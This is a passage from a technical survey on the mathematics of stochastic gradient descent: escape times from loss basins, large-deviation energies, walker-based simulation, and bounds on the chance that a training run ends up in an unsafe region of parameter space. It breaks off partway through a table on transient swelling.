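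$$S(\varphi) = \frac12\int \big(\dot\varphi+\nabla f\big)^{\!\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\dot\varphi+\nabla f\big)\,dt ,$$

which measures how much the noise must do to hold the run to that path against the drift. A path that follows the drift downhill costs nothing. The quasi-potential $V(\theta)$ is the lowest cost of any path from the minimum to $\theta$, and for small $\eta$ the mean exit time grows like $e^{V_0/\eta}$, where $V_0$ is the smallest value of $V$ on the edge. With equal noise the cheapest way up retraces the way down, which gives $V = 2(f-f(a))/s^2$ and the Eyring–Kramers exponent again.

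In *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* (2019), Hu, Zhu and colleagues use this to construct an example in which unequal noise speeds up escape. In *Exponential Escape Efficiency of SGD from Sharp Minima in Non-Stationary Regime* (2021), Ibayashi and Imaizumi start the run at the minimum, so they don't have to assume it has reached a stationary distribution. They doubt that large networks ever reach one, since the time required can grow with the number of parameters. Their exponent contains the sharpness to the power −1/2 because they use $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ in the action instead of the standard $\Sigma^{-1}$. The standard action gives the power −1 for a bowl cut off at a constant height, which agrees with Xie and colleagues.

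Such results determine only the exponent of the exit time. Multiplying the exit time by a million would leave the limit unchanged, so these results can't supply the numbers in the table above. They also usually require noise in every direction, but Chaudhari and Soatto found noise in only a small fraction of directions. Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* (2024) extends the exponential escape result to noise more general than additive Gaussian. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) bounds the mean exit time at a finite step size and allows directions without noise. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis to sequences of exits that end at the global minimum.

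Heavy-tailed noise changes how the exit rate depends on step size. In *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025), the exit rate per step scales like $\eta^{J(\alpha-1)+1}$, where $\alpha$ is the tail index and $J$ is the number of large jumps needed to escape. *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2026) also uses the minimum number of jumps, which can exceed one when the length of each step is capped. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and three jumps, halving the step size multiplies the number of steps before exit by about six, not 44,000. It is therefore worth checking the tail of the noise before relying on a small step size to hold a run in a safe basin.

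### Basins in deep networks

The Eyring–Kramers formula assumes an isolated minimum with positive curvature in every direction, and a barrier much higher than the temperature. Deep networks often violate both assumptions. Along a flat direction the curvature is zero, so the Hessian determinant at the minimum is zero and the formula doesn't apply. In the example with $\eta = 0.1$, if the barrier is only 0.05, the formula gives an exit time of 170 steps, while settling to within 1% takes about 46. Those times are too close for a quasi-stationary distribution to be much use.

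There may be no barrier between minima. Xie and colleagues cite a finding by Felix Draxler and co-authors that nearly flat paths connect the minima of deep networks. They consider movement along these paths negligible, because noise proportional to curvature vanishes in a flat direction. That seems too strong, because noise across a path can also move a run along it. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda(x)\,y^2$, a valley whose floor runs along $x$. Noise in $y$ alone produces an average drift of $-\tfrac12\lambda'(x)\,\mathbb{E}[y^2]$ in $x$, which carries the run towards the wider part of the valley and can thus take it from one minimum to another without crossing a barrier.

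A run can take a long time to leave a region even when there is no barrier. Lelièvre gives the example of two boxes with a level floor, joined by a narrow corridor. A run stays in one box for a long time because it rarely reaches the corridor. In a space with millions of dimensions, a narrow exit could delay a run longer than a high barrier would.

Nobody can list all the passes out of a large network's basin, and a calculation based on one known pass leaves out the rest. If there are ten passes like the one in the example, the chance of leaving within 100,000 steps at $\eta = 0.1$ is 51% instead of 7%. An estimate from a single pass should therefore count as a lower bound on the chance of leaving, but a safety argument needs an upper bound.

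It makes more sense to define $\Omega$ by behaviour, for instance as the set of parameters that pass a given safety test, and to measure the exit rate by simulation. This works as long as runs settle inside $\Omega$ much faster than they leave, even if the basins and barriers are unknown.

### Killing walkers and copying survivors

Simulating the quasi-stationary distribution with ordinary runs is wasteful, because the runs that leave are lost. The Fleming–Viot method keeps the number constant:

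1. Start $N$ copies of the process, called walkers, inside $\Omega$.
2. Let them move independently, each with its own noise.
3. When a walker leaves, delete it and replace it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
4. Continue until the distribution of the walkers stops changing.

With many walkers and enough time, the walkers' positions approximate $\nu$. Once the positions have settled, the number of deletions divided by the total time across all walkers estimates $\lambda_1$. In the example with $\eta = 0.1$, 100 walkers taking 100,000 steps each would touch the ridge about 14 times, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 25%. At $\eta = 0.05$, they would almost certainly never touch it in the same number of steps.

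The exponential law also implies that if 100 walkers start independently from $\nu$, the first exit among them comes on average 100 times sooner than the exit of a single walker. Lelièvre analyses parallel replica dynamics, a method for simulating molecules that relies on this. For a neural network, each walker is a full training run, so the method shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. It is realistic for small models or short stretches of training.

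It is hard to tell when the walkers have settled. A standard check, the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, tracks some summary of the state and divides its variance over all the walkers' histories by the average variance within one walker's history. A ratio near 1 suggests that the walkers have all explored the same region. But the ratio approaches 1 only like $1/t$, while the distribution converges exponentially, so the check tends to detect settling much too late.

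*Learning on-the-fly quasi-stationarity diagnostics from low-dimensional surrogates* (Blassel, 2026) replaces the Gelman–Rubin ratio with a small recurrent neural network. The network reads a sequence of histograms of the walkers' positions and outputs the probability that they have settled. It was trained on simulations of simple one-dimensional processes, for which the true settling time can be computed. Given one settled and one unsettled simulation of the same kind, it ranked them correctly 96% of the time, compared with 82% for Gelman–Rubin. It failed to report settling within ten times the true settling time in 0.3% of simulations at a lenient threshold and 1% at a strict one, compared with 9.7% and 50% for Gelman–Rubin. However, Gelman–Rubin reported settling too early less often.

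Both methods can go wrong if $\Omega$ contains smaller traps. Walkers that have settled in one trap look like walkers that have settled across all of $\Omega$, and Blassel suspects this explains the network's overconfidence in some low-temperature simulations. The method also needs a summary statistic that settles as slowly as the full process. For a training run, the loss and the alarm function are natural candidates, but both could level off while the weights are still drifting along a flat direction towards the failure region.

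## The long-run share of each basin and the time to reach it

If training goes on for long enough, a run keeps moving from one basin to another. The share of time it spends in each one depends on how hard it is to move between every pair of basins, in each direction. Azizian and colleagues calculate these shares with large-deviation theory, the branch of probability that studies how fast the chance of a rare event shrinks. They analyze SGD's discrete steps directly instead of approximating them with a diffusion, so their results also cover noise that isn't Gaussian.

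### The cost of moving against the gradient

To follow a path $\varphi(t)$ through parameter space, a run needs minibatch gradients that average $-\dot\varphi$ along the way. The true gradient contributes $\nabla f$, so the noise has to average $v = -\dot\varphi - \nabla f$. An average of many independent errors is usually close to zero. The chance that $n$ of them average $v$ is roughly $e^{-nL(\theta,v)}$, where

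$$L(\theta,v) = \max_p\,\{p\cdot v - K(\theta,p)\}, \qquad K(\theta,p) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{p\cdot Z}\big] .$$

A unit of time contains $1/\eta$ steps, so the probability that the run stays close to the whole path is about

$$e^{-S(\varphi)/\eta}, \qquad S(\varphi) = \int L\big(\varphi,\,-\dot\varphi-\nabla f(\varphi)\big)\,dt .$$

For Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ in every direction, $L = |v|^2/2s^2$, and $S$ is the same path cost that governs exits from a single basin. Other noise gives a different $L$, which matters most for rare events. In the earlier example of Poisson gradients, ten gradients with mean 1 had to add up to 30. The true $L$ is $3\log 3 - 2 \approx 1.30$ per step, while a Gaussian with the same variance gives 2. Over ten steps the difference is 7.0, or a factor of $e^{7.0}\approx 1{,}100$ in probability, which accounts for most of the diffusion's factor-of-2,000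 error in that example.

Under equal Gaussian noise, the cheapest way up retraces the way down at the same speed. To see why the speed matters, let the run go straight up the slope at $c$ times the speed at which gradient descent would come down. The noise must then average $-(1+c)\nabla f$, while the loss rises at the rate $c|\nabla f|^2$. A climb of height $\Delta$ therefore costs

$$\frac{(1+c)^2}{2c}\,\frac{\Delta}{s^2} .$$

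This is smallest at $c=1$, where it equals $2\Delta/s^2$. Climbing at half or twice that speed costs $2.25\,\Delta/s^2$.

Azizian and colleagues apply the quasi-potential, the minimum action over all paths between two points, to moves between the critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero. These points form connected pieces, each of which may be a single minimum, saddle or maximum, or an entire flat valley floor. The transition cost $B_{ij}$ is the quasi-potential from piece $i$ to piece $j$. It usually differs from $B_{ji}$ because leaving a deep basin is harder than entering it.

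### From transition costs to shares

A run spends nearly all its time near critical points, so its long-run behaviour resembles that of a Markov chain with one state per piece and transition probabilities of about $e^{-B_{ij}/\eta}$. Proving this resemblance is the hard part, and Malick (2026), in *The long-run behaviour of SGD on nonconvex functions*, puts the proof at 100 pages. The rest is a standard fact about finite Markov chains.

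That fact involves trees. A tree pointing to state $i$ gives every other state exactly one outgoing arrow, in such a way that following the arrows always leads to $i$. Multiply the transition probabilities along a tree's arrows, and add up these products over all the trees pointing to $i$. The long-run share of state $i$ is proportional to the total. Here each product is $e^{-(\text{sum of costs})/\eta}$, so at a small step size the cheapest tree accounts for almost all of the total. Its cost is the energy of the piece:

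$$E_i = \min_{\text{trees to } i}\ \sum_{j\to k} B_{jk}, \qquad \text{share of } i \;\propto\; e^{-E_i/\eta} .$$

Take three basins with costs $B_{12}=1$, $B_{21}=3$, $B_{23}=2$, $B_{32}=1$ and $B_{13}=B_{31}=4$. Three trees point to each basin.

| Basin | Costs of the trees pointing to it | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3→2→1: 1+3 = 4; 2→3→1: 2+4 = 6; 2→1 and 3→1: 3+4 = 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 1→2 and 3→2: 1+1 = 2; 1→3→2: 4+1 = 5; 3→1→2: 4+1 = 5 | 2 |
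| 3 | 1→2→3: 1+2 = 3; 1→3 and 2→3: 4+2 = 6; 2→1→3: 3+4 = 7 | 3 |

Basin 2 has the lowest energy. At $\eta = 0.2$, basin 3 gets $e^{-1/0.2}$, or about 0.7%, of basin 2's share, and basin 1 gets $e^{-2/0.2}$, or about 0.005%. (Here $B_{13}$ is the cost of a direct move. The detour through basin 2 costs only 3, so the quasi-potential, which allows detours, would be 3 as well. The energies are the same either way.)

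These numbers differ by only a few factors of $e$, so many poor basins can together outweigh a good one. About 150 basins with the energy of basin 3 would match basin 2.

With equal Gaussian noise, the trees lead back to the Gibbs density. Reversing a path from $i$ to $j$ changes its cost by $-2(f_j-f_i)/s^2$, so $B_{ij}+2f_i/s^2$ is the same in both directions. Every piece except the root has exactly one outgoing arrow. If we add $2f_j/s^2$ for each of those pieces, the cost of a tree depends only on which pieces it connects and not on where it points. The same set of connections is then cheapest for every root, which leaves

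$$E_i = \frac{2f_i}{s^2} + \text{constant} .$$

The three-basin example fits this pattern, with a row of basins whose minima have $2f/s^2$ equal to 4, 2 and 3, separated by ridges at 5 and 4. If the noise variance instead grows with the loss as $\sigma_1^2(f+\sigma_0^2)$, the energy becomes $(2/\sigma_1^2)\log(f+\sigma_0^2)$. The shares then follow a power of the loss, much like the exit rates under such noise.

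### The four theorems

Azizian and colleagues assume the following:

- The loss grows without limit far from the origin, its gradient changes at a bounded rate, and its critical points form finitely many smoothly connected pieces.
- The noise has mean zero and some variance in every direction at every point. It grows at most in proportion to $|\theta|$, and its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.
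- Far from the origin, the squared length of the gradient exceeds $16\log 6 \approx 29$ times $d$ times the noise level.
- Every transition cost is finite.

Let $\pi$ be any stationary distribution of SGD, whether or not it is the only one. For a small enough step size, four results hold:

1. The share of a small neighbourhood $U_i$ of piece $i$ follows its energy. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, $\eta\log\pi(U_i)$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $-(E_i - \min_j E_j)$.
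2. For every piece that is not a local minimum, such as a saddle, some local minimum has an exponentially larger share.
3. The neighbourhoods of all the critical points together hold at least $1-e^{-c/\eta}$ of the probability, for some $c>0$.
4. The neighbourhoods of the pieces with the lowest energy alone hold at least $1-e^{-c/\eta}$, with another constant $c$.

The same statements apply to the average share of time over a finite run, provided that the run is long enough.

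The growth conditions are mild, and weight decay satisfies them when the gradient on each example is bounded. The requirement of noise in every direction is a more serious problem, because a network with more parameters than training examples violates it unless someone deliberately adds noise. The theorems also cover only plain SGD, and Malick still listed momentum and Adam as open problems in June 2026.

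A step size that is "small enough" can also be too small to use in practice. In a bowl with curvature 1 and $s=1$, the mean squared distance from the minimum is about $\eta d/2$. If the third theorem's neighbourhoods have radius 0.1, a typical run must be within 0.1 of the minimum, which with a billion parameters requires $\eta$ below $2\times10^{-11}$. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ also includes the effect of each basin's width. In the earlier comparison of a wide and a narrow basin, the narrow one has the lower energy, but the wide one holds 21 times as much probability at $\eta s^2 = 0.005$.

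Azizian and colleagues illustrate the theorems on the Himmelblau function, which has nine critical points: four minima, four saddles and a local maximum. They collected 1,000 samples of SGD with $\eta = 0.01$ over 20,000 steps and plotted their density against the predicted one. The samples piled up at the four minima, as predicted. But all four minima have a loss of exactly zero, so under equal Gaussian noise their energies are tied. The experiment therefore confirms that SGD concentrates at minima and avoids saddles, but it is not much of a test of how SGD divides its time among minima of different energy. (For a small step size, the curvatures alone would give the widest of the four about 34% of the probability and the narrowest about 16%.)

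### Why the favoured basin may not be the deepest

The energies depend on the noise as well as the loss. If the noise variance inside basin 2 of the three-basin example is four times as large and the loss surface is unchanged, the two barriers to leaving basin 2 fall to a quarter of their earlier values, giving $B_{21}=0.75$ and $B_{23}=0.5$. The smallest tree totals are now 1.75 for basin 1, 2 for basin 2 and 1.5 for basin 3. Basin 2 still has the lowest loss but is now the least likely. At $\eta=0.2$, the shares are roughly 21%, 6% and 73%.

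With only two basins the comparison is simpler, since one arrow makes a tree. The energy of each basin is the cost of leaving the other one. Malick gives this example, with a ridge $q$ between minima $p_1$ and $p_2$ and different noise in each basin:

$$E_1 = \frac{2\,(f(q)-f(p_2))}{\sigma_2^2}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{2\,(f(q)-f(p_1))}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

If the noise around $p_1$ is weak enough, $E_2$ is larger than $E_1$ and the run spends most of its time near $p_1$, however shallow that basin is. (Malick's slide prints the final inequality the wrong way round.)

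Azizian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any tree that points to another basin must include an arrow out of basin $i$, so every other basin's energy is at least the minimum action needed to leave $i$. The energy of $i$ is at most the sum of the minimum actions needed to reach it from each of the other basins. If the noise is weak near $i$ and strong elsewhere, leaving $i$ requires a large action and reaching it a small one, so $i$ has the lowest energy.

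They apply this to noise proportional to both the loss and the curvature, the form that Mori, Ziyin and co-authors proposed for neural networks. The barrier to leaving a minimum then scales with one over its curvature but only with the logarithm of the loss, so flatness matters more than depth. A developer therefore can't find the dominant basin by comparing losses. A flat, low-noise region of unsafe models could hold most of the long-run probability even if a safe model fits the data better.

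Estimating the energies of a real network is still an open problem. Nobody has a list of the pieces, and finding the weight of each transition between them requires a search over paths in a space with millions of dimensions. The number of trees is a lesser obstacle. With ten pieces, 100 million trees point to each one, but standard graph algorithms find the tree with the lowest total weight without listing the rest.

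### The same trees in game theory

Economists use these trees to explain which social conventions last. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied populations that play a game repeatedly. People usually choose a good reply to what others have been doing, but sometimes make mistakes. Without mistakes, a population can stay with any of several conventions forever. With rare but continuing mistakes, it typically spends almost all of its time in one of them, which Young calls stochastically stable.

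A later paper, *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young, 1996), works through a case with three conventions for owning property in a marriage: the man owns everything, the woman owns everything, or they own it jointly. A sole owner gets a payoff of 5 and the other partner 1, while joint owners get 3 each. The difficulty of moving between conventions is the fraction of one group that must deviate by mistake before the other group wants to switch. This is 1/6 from one kind of sole ownership to the other, 1/4 from sole to joint ownership, and 3/8 from joint to sole ownership.

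A tree pointing to joint ownership requires at least 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.42, mistakes per group member, while a tree pointing to either kind of sole ownership requires at least 1/6 + 3/8, or about 0.54. With 24 people in each group, these minimums are 10 and 13 mistakes. The long-run share of joint ownership therefore approaches 1 as mistakes become rarer. The number of mistakes corresponds to the path cost in SGD, and making mistakes rarer corresponds to reducing the step size.

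### Whether a run lasts long enough

Long-run shares are of no use to a run that ends before its first crossing. Leaving out the factors in front of the exponential, a move with cost $B$ takes about $e^{B/\eta}$ steps. A run of $N$ steps can therefore be expected to make moves with costs up to about $\eta\log N$. For the original three-basin example and a million steps, this gives:

| Step size $\eta$ | Largest cost within reach | Moves the run is likely to make |
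|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1→2, 2→3 and 3→2 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1→2 and 3→2 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | none |

At $\eta=0.1$, a run starting in basin 3 reaches basin 2 after about 22,000 steps and very probably stays there. At $\eta=0.05$, the long-run distribution is more concentrated, with more than 99.9999% of the probability in basin 2, but it is less relevant to the run, because a run starting in basin 3 has only about a 0.2% chance of leaving in a million steps.

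The sequel, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, bounds the mean number of steps SGD takes to reach a chosen target. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a small enough step size $\eta$, this mean lies between $e^{(E-\varepsilon)/\eta}$ and $e^{(E+\varepsilon)/\eta}$, where $E$ now depends on the starting point and the target. The lower bound also requires the target to attract nearby runs strongly enough. Both bounds have the same leading exponent, $E/\eta$, but they can be far apart in practice. At $\eta = 0.01$, a tolerance of 0.1 allows the mean to differ from $e^{E/\eta}$ by a factor of about 22,000 in either direction.

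The researchers tested the formula on a modified version of the three-hump camel function, a function of two variables with three minima in a row. Runs started near the middle minimum. The target, the global minimum, was on one side, and a trap deeper than the starting basin was on the other. The gradient noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 50. For each of several step sizes, they timed how long 500 runs took to come within 0.01 of the target. The logarithm of the time grew linearly with $1/\eta$. A line fitted freely to the data had an $R^2$ of 0.99, and a line with the slope fixed by the theory had an $R^2$ of 0.97. These fits are good support for the exponent, but they don't test the absolute number of steps, because the intercepts of both lines were fitted to the data.

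The theoretical slope comes from the trap, which a run need not enter at all:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \approx \exp\!\Big(\frac{2\,(f(\text{ridge before target}) - f(\text{trap}))}{\eta\,\sigma^2}\Big) .$$

A simple calculation shows why the trap dominates the mean time to reach the target. Suppose that the transition cost is 2 from the middle basin to the target, 2.5 from the middle basin into the trap, and 5 from the trap back out. At $\eta=0.25$, a run leaves the middle basin after about 2,600 steps on average, and 88% of runs go straight to the target. The other 12% fall into the trap and stay there for about $e^{20}$, or 485 million, steps on average. The mean time to reach the target is therefore about 66 million steps, almost all of it due to the minority of runs that fall into the trap. The times in the camel experiment also had two peaks, which roughly matched direct and trapped runs.

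This matters a great deal if the target is something to avoid. The proofs hold for any collection of critical pieces as the target, so it could be an unsafe minimum instead of the best one. About 88% of runs of 100,000 steps would then reach the unsafe minimum, even though the mean time to reach it is 66 million steps. Assessing safety requires the probability of arriving before training ends, and the mean can be a very poor guide to that probability.

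*A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Zhang, Liang and Charikar, 2017) analyses the time to reach an arbitrary subset of parameter space when training adds Gaussian noise to each step. The analysis doesn't require the subset to contain critical points, which is useful because a failure region may lie partway up a slope. Its main application shows that if the loss on the training data stays close to the loss on the whole population, the method finds an approximate local minimum of the population loss in polynomial time.

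Wide networks may have no traps. If every local minimum is global, $E$ is zero for the target consisting of all global minima, and the time to reach that target does not grow exponentially with $1/\eta$. The sequel cites proofs that, under some conditions, every local minimum is global if one hidden layer is at least as wide as the number of training examples. It also cites a result that the remaining traps can be arbitrarily shallow in networks whose layers are about as wide as the square root of that number. But these results concern reaching any global minimum. If some global minima are safe and others are not, the time to get from one kind to the other can still be exponential in $1/\eta$.

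### Why an older bound is empty for SGD

An alternative is to bound how far the distribution of the run is from the stationary one at each step. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, did this for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, with added noise of variance $2\eta/\beta$ per coordinate at each step, where $1/\beta$ is the temperature. They measure the gap by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one would have to move the parameters to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound has two parts. With exact gradients and time $t=k\eta$, and leaving out constants, it is

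$$(\beta+d)\,\eta^{1/4}\,t \;+\; \frac{\beta+d}{\sqrt{\lambda_*}}\;e^{-\lambda_* t/(\beta(\beta+d))} .$$

The left term bounds how far the discrete steps have strayed from the Langevin diffusion, and it grows with time. The right term bounds how far the diffusion still is from its Gibbs distribution, and it shrinks at a rate set by the spectral gap

$$\lambda_* = \inf_g \frac{\int |\nabla g|^2\,d\pi}{\int g^2\,d\pi} ,$$

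where $g$ ranges over smooth functions that average zero under the Gibbs distribution $\pi$. (With many possible datasets, $\lambda_*$ is the smallest gap among them.) To make the whole bound small, one chooses $t$ large enough to deal with the right term and then $\eta$ small enough to deal with the left.

That order of choices works only if $\beta$ stays fixed while $\eta$ shrinks. SGD's own noise corresponds to $\beta = 2/(\eta s^2)$, so a smaller step size also lowers the temperature. When there are several basins, the spectral gap then shrinks exponentially in $\beta$. With two basins, for example, $g$ can be positive in one and negative in the other, changing only on the ridge between them. Almost no probability lies on the ridge, so the numerator is of order $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the barrier height. Raginsky and colleagues note that with multiple minima, $1/\lambda_*$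 unavoidably depends exponentially on $\beta$.

The time needed for the right term therefore grows like $e^{2\Delta/(\eta s^2)}$. With a barrier of 0.5 and $s=1$, this is 22,000 at $\eta=0.1$ and 485 million at $\eta=0.05$. The factor $\eta^{1/4}$ falls only from 0.56 to 0.47, so halving the step size makes the left term about 18,000 times larger, before counting the factor $\beta+d$. The bound still holds, but it is far larger than the width of the region of parameter space the run would ever explore. Azizian and colleagues estimate the transitions of SGD itself, so they accumulate no tracking error, although those transitions take just as long to occur.

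### Selection that ends before equilibrium

In practice, a run may settle on a basin early in training, while the loss surface around it is still changing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small fully connected network on handwritten digits and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they continued training with the gradient on all the data, which has no noise and so takes the model to the bottom of whichever basin it was in. To compare two of the resulting models, they divided the number of test images that both misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified.

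Models continued from early checkpoints could differ substantially, but those continued from checkpoints after a certain point, called the freezing time, all ended up similar. In most settings the freezing time came no later than the step at which the network first classified every training image correctly. Until then, later checkpoints led to flatter minima with lower test loss, which suggests that the run was moving between valleys and not just descending into one.

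They then varied the step size from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs from the same starting weights at each setting. Stronger noise, meaning a larger ratio of step size to batch size, delayed freezing even when they measured time as $\eta$ times the number of steps. It also made the endpoints further apart and flatter on average.

This last result seems to conflict with the stationary distribution. In their two-valley model, the noise is proportional to the curvature, and at any fixed stage of training stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley. But the valleys also become flatter as training proceeds, and the barrier between them grows. A noisier run keeps crossing until a later stage, when the preference is stronger. Let $\gamma>1$ be the ratio of the two valleys' flatness. Their formula implies that doubling the noise multiplies the odds of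 ending in the flatter valley by $2^{(\gamma-1)/2}$, which is about 2.8 for $\gamma=4$. (Their Fokker–Planck equation omits the extra drift that comes from position-dependent noise. Including it would favour the flatter valley by a further factor of $\gamma$ at each stage, so the direction of the result stays the same.)

The evidence for freezing is good for small image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues also report support for it in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It is less clear how much of the freezing comes from barriers. Their network eventually fits every training image, so its gradient noise dies away, and a run without noise stops exploring even where there is no barrier. Two models that make the same mistakes may also lie in different basins. A language model keeps its gradient noise to the end of training, so it might keep moving between basins for longer. But its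 developers usually lower the step size, which proportionally reduces the largest barrier training can cross, $\eta\log N$.

If a run freezes early, its chance of ending in an unsafe basin depends on where it was when it froze, and may depend little on the energies of the final loss surface. A developer could estimate that chance by branching many runs from an early checkpoint, giving each one different minibatches, and counting how many freeze in an unsafe basin.

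## Bounding the probability of being in a failure region

Counting runs is a poor way to measure very small probabilities, since an event with a one-in-a-billion chance will almost certainly not appear in a thousand runs. A mathematical bound doesn't depend on observing the event. Oberman derives several bounds for a deliberately simple case, Langevin dynamics in a single basin. These bounds limit the probability that a run is in the failure region $A$ at a given time, not the probability that it ever enters $A$.

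The loss $f$ has its minimum at $\theta^\ast$, and its curvature lies between $m>0$ and $L$ in every direction at every point. It is therefore strongly convex and has only one basin. The noise is equal in all directions, so the stationary distribution $\pi$ is the Gibbs distribution. Every model in the failure region $A$ has a loss that exceeds $f(\theta^\ast)$ by at least the energy gap $\Delta$.

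### The long-run probability

Two facts limit $\pi(A)$. On $A$, the energy gap makes the Gibbs density smaller than at the minimum by a factor of at least $e^{2\Delta/(\eta s^2)}$. And because the curvature never exceeds $L$, the density spreads over at least the volume it would have in a bowl of curvature $L$. That volume is $\ell^d$, where $\ell = \sqrt{3.14\,\eta s^2/L}$. Together they give

$$\pi(A) \le \frac{\mathrm{vol}(A)}{\ell^{\,d}}\;e^{-2\Delta/(\eta s^2)} .$$

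If we write the volume ratio as $e^{-cd/2}$ and collect the remaining factors in a constant $K$, we get Oberman's main result, $\pi(A)\le K e^{-cd/2}$. This bound is exponentially small in the number of parameters $d$ if $c$ is positive.

With $\eta=0.001$ and $s=L=1$, $\ell$ is about 0.056. If the failure region is a cube with sides of 0.05 in 1,000 dimensions, the volume ratio is about $10^{-50}$. If the sides are 0.06, the ratio is more than $10^{29}$, and the bound is small only if the energy gap is large enough to offset it.

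A second bound uses only the energy gap. The average distance of a settled run from the minimum is at most $\sqrt{d\eta s^2/(2m)}$, and the distance rarely exceeds its average by much. Every point of $A$ is at least $\sqrt{2\Delta/L}$ away. If that is the larger of the two distances, then

$$\pi(A) \le \exp\!\Big[-\frac{m}{\eta s^2}\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{2\Delta}{L}}-\sqrt{\tfrac{d\,\eta s^2}{2m}}\Big)^2\Big] .$$

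This requires $\Delta > dL\eta s^2/(4m)$. When all the curvatures are equal, the threshold is $d\eta s^2/4$, which is exactly the average height of a settled run above the minimum. That height was 0.25 in the earlier example with 10,000 parameters and $\eta s^2=0.0001$. In that example, a failure region that starts 0.5 above the minimum has probability below $e^{-857}$. If it starts at 0.26, the bound is 14%, and at 0.25 or below there is no bound.

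The energy gap therefore rules out models that fit the data clearly worse than a typical model from the run. This is not very surprising, and it helps little against an unsafe model that fits the data about as well as a typical one.

### Regions that do not shrink with dimension

A quadratic loss with equal curvatures meets Oberman's assumptions about the loss and the energy gap when the failure region $A$ is the half-space $\theta_1 > a$, where $a > 0$. If $a$ is three long-run standard deviations from the minimum, then $\pi(A)$ is 0.13% whether the model has ten parameters or ten billion, because the other coordinates are independent of $\theta_1$.

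Both bounds still hold here, but neither is useful. The half-space has infinite volume, and the energy bound is 14% for one parameter and uninformative for nine or more.

A failure region that takes up a fixed fraction of directions behaves the same way. Suppose a model is unsafe if it lies in a certain 0.1% of directions from the minimum, unless it is very close to the minimum. If the curvatures are equal, every direction is equally likely, so $\pi(A)$ is close to 0.1% whenever the number of dimensions is large.

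The probability of being in the region is therefore exponentially small in $d$ only if the region fills an exponentially small share of the volume in which training moves. Oberman's remark on regions cut out by a few coordinates is too optimistic, because the probability of such a region depends on those few coordinates and not on $d$. If a failure needs 20 independent coordinates each to be more than one standard deviation above its mean, its probability is about $10^{-16}$. The exponent is proportional to the number of constrained coordinates, so it would be the same in a model a million times as large.

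The probability of an unsafe behaviour depends on how many separate conditions it needs. If a single combination of weights crossing a threshold is enough to cause it, adding parameters doesn't make it rarer.

### From the long run to a given time

A bound on $\pi(A)$ applies only once the run has settled. To cover earlier times, let $p_t$ be the density of runs at time $t$ and let $r_t = p_t/\pi$ be its ratio to the stationary density. The chi-squared divergence measures how far the starting distribution is from the stationary one:

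$$\chi_0^2 = \int (r_0-1)^2\,d\pi .$$

The proof needs the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary if its slope is small. For every smooth function $g$ with average zero under $\pi$, strong convexity gives

$$\int g^2\,d\pi \;\le\; \frac{\eta s^2}{2m}\int|\nabla g|^2\,d\pi .$$

Under the Fokker–Planck equation, $\int(r_t-1)^2 d\pi$ falls at the rate $\eta s^2\int|\nabla r_t|^2 d\pi$. The Poincaré inequality implies that this rate is at least $2m\int(r_t-1)^2 d\pi$, so $\int(r_t-1)^2 d\pi$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2mt}$.

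The next step turns this into a statement about $A$. Let $1_A$ be the function that equals 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_t\in A)-\pi(A) = \int (r_t-1)\big(1_A-\pi(A)\big)\,d\pi .$$

Subtracting the constant $\pi(A)$ changes nothing, because $r_t-1$ averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the root-mean-square of $r_t-1$ times that of $1_A-\pi(A)$. The first is at most $\sqrt{\chi_0^2}\,e^{-mt}$ and the second is at most $\sqrt{\pi(A)}$, so

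$$\mathbb{P}(\theta_t\in A) \le \pi(A)\Big(1+\sqrt{\chi_0^2/\pi(A)}\;e^{-mt}\Big) .$$

This holds for a region of any shape. The term in brackets falls to 2 at time

$$t_\star = \frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{\chi_0^2}{\pi(A)} ,$$

which Oberman calls the burn-in. From then on, the run is in the failure region with at most twice the long-run probability. Before that, the bound can exceed 1 and so be useless.

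The divergence $\chi_0^2$ also has to be finite. If the starting weights are drawn from a Gaussian centred on the minimum, with the same variance in every direction, Oberman's formula gives a finite value when that variance is below $\eta s^2/L$. With $\eta=0.001$, $s=1$ and $L=10$, the starting weights must have a standard deviation below 0.01. Runs that start from a single point have infinite $\chi_0^2$, so time has to be measured from slightly later, once noise has spread the weights out.

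### Transient swelling

A run can be very likely to be in a region before it reaches equilibrium, even if it is almost never there afterwards. Oberman's example has one parameter $\theta$, with $f=\theta^2/2$ and $\eta s^2=2$, so the stationary distribution is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. All runs start at $\theta=10$, and the failure region is the interval from 4 to 6. At time $t$, $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean $10e^{-t}$ and variance $1-e^{-2t}$.

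| Time | Probability of being in [4, 6] | Multiple of the long-run probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ | 75% | 24,000 |
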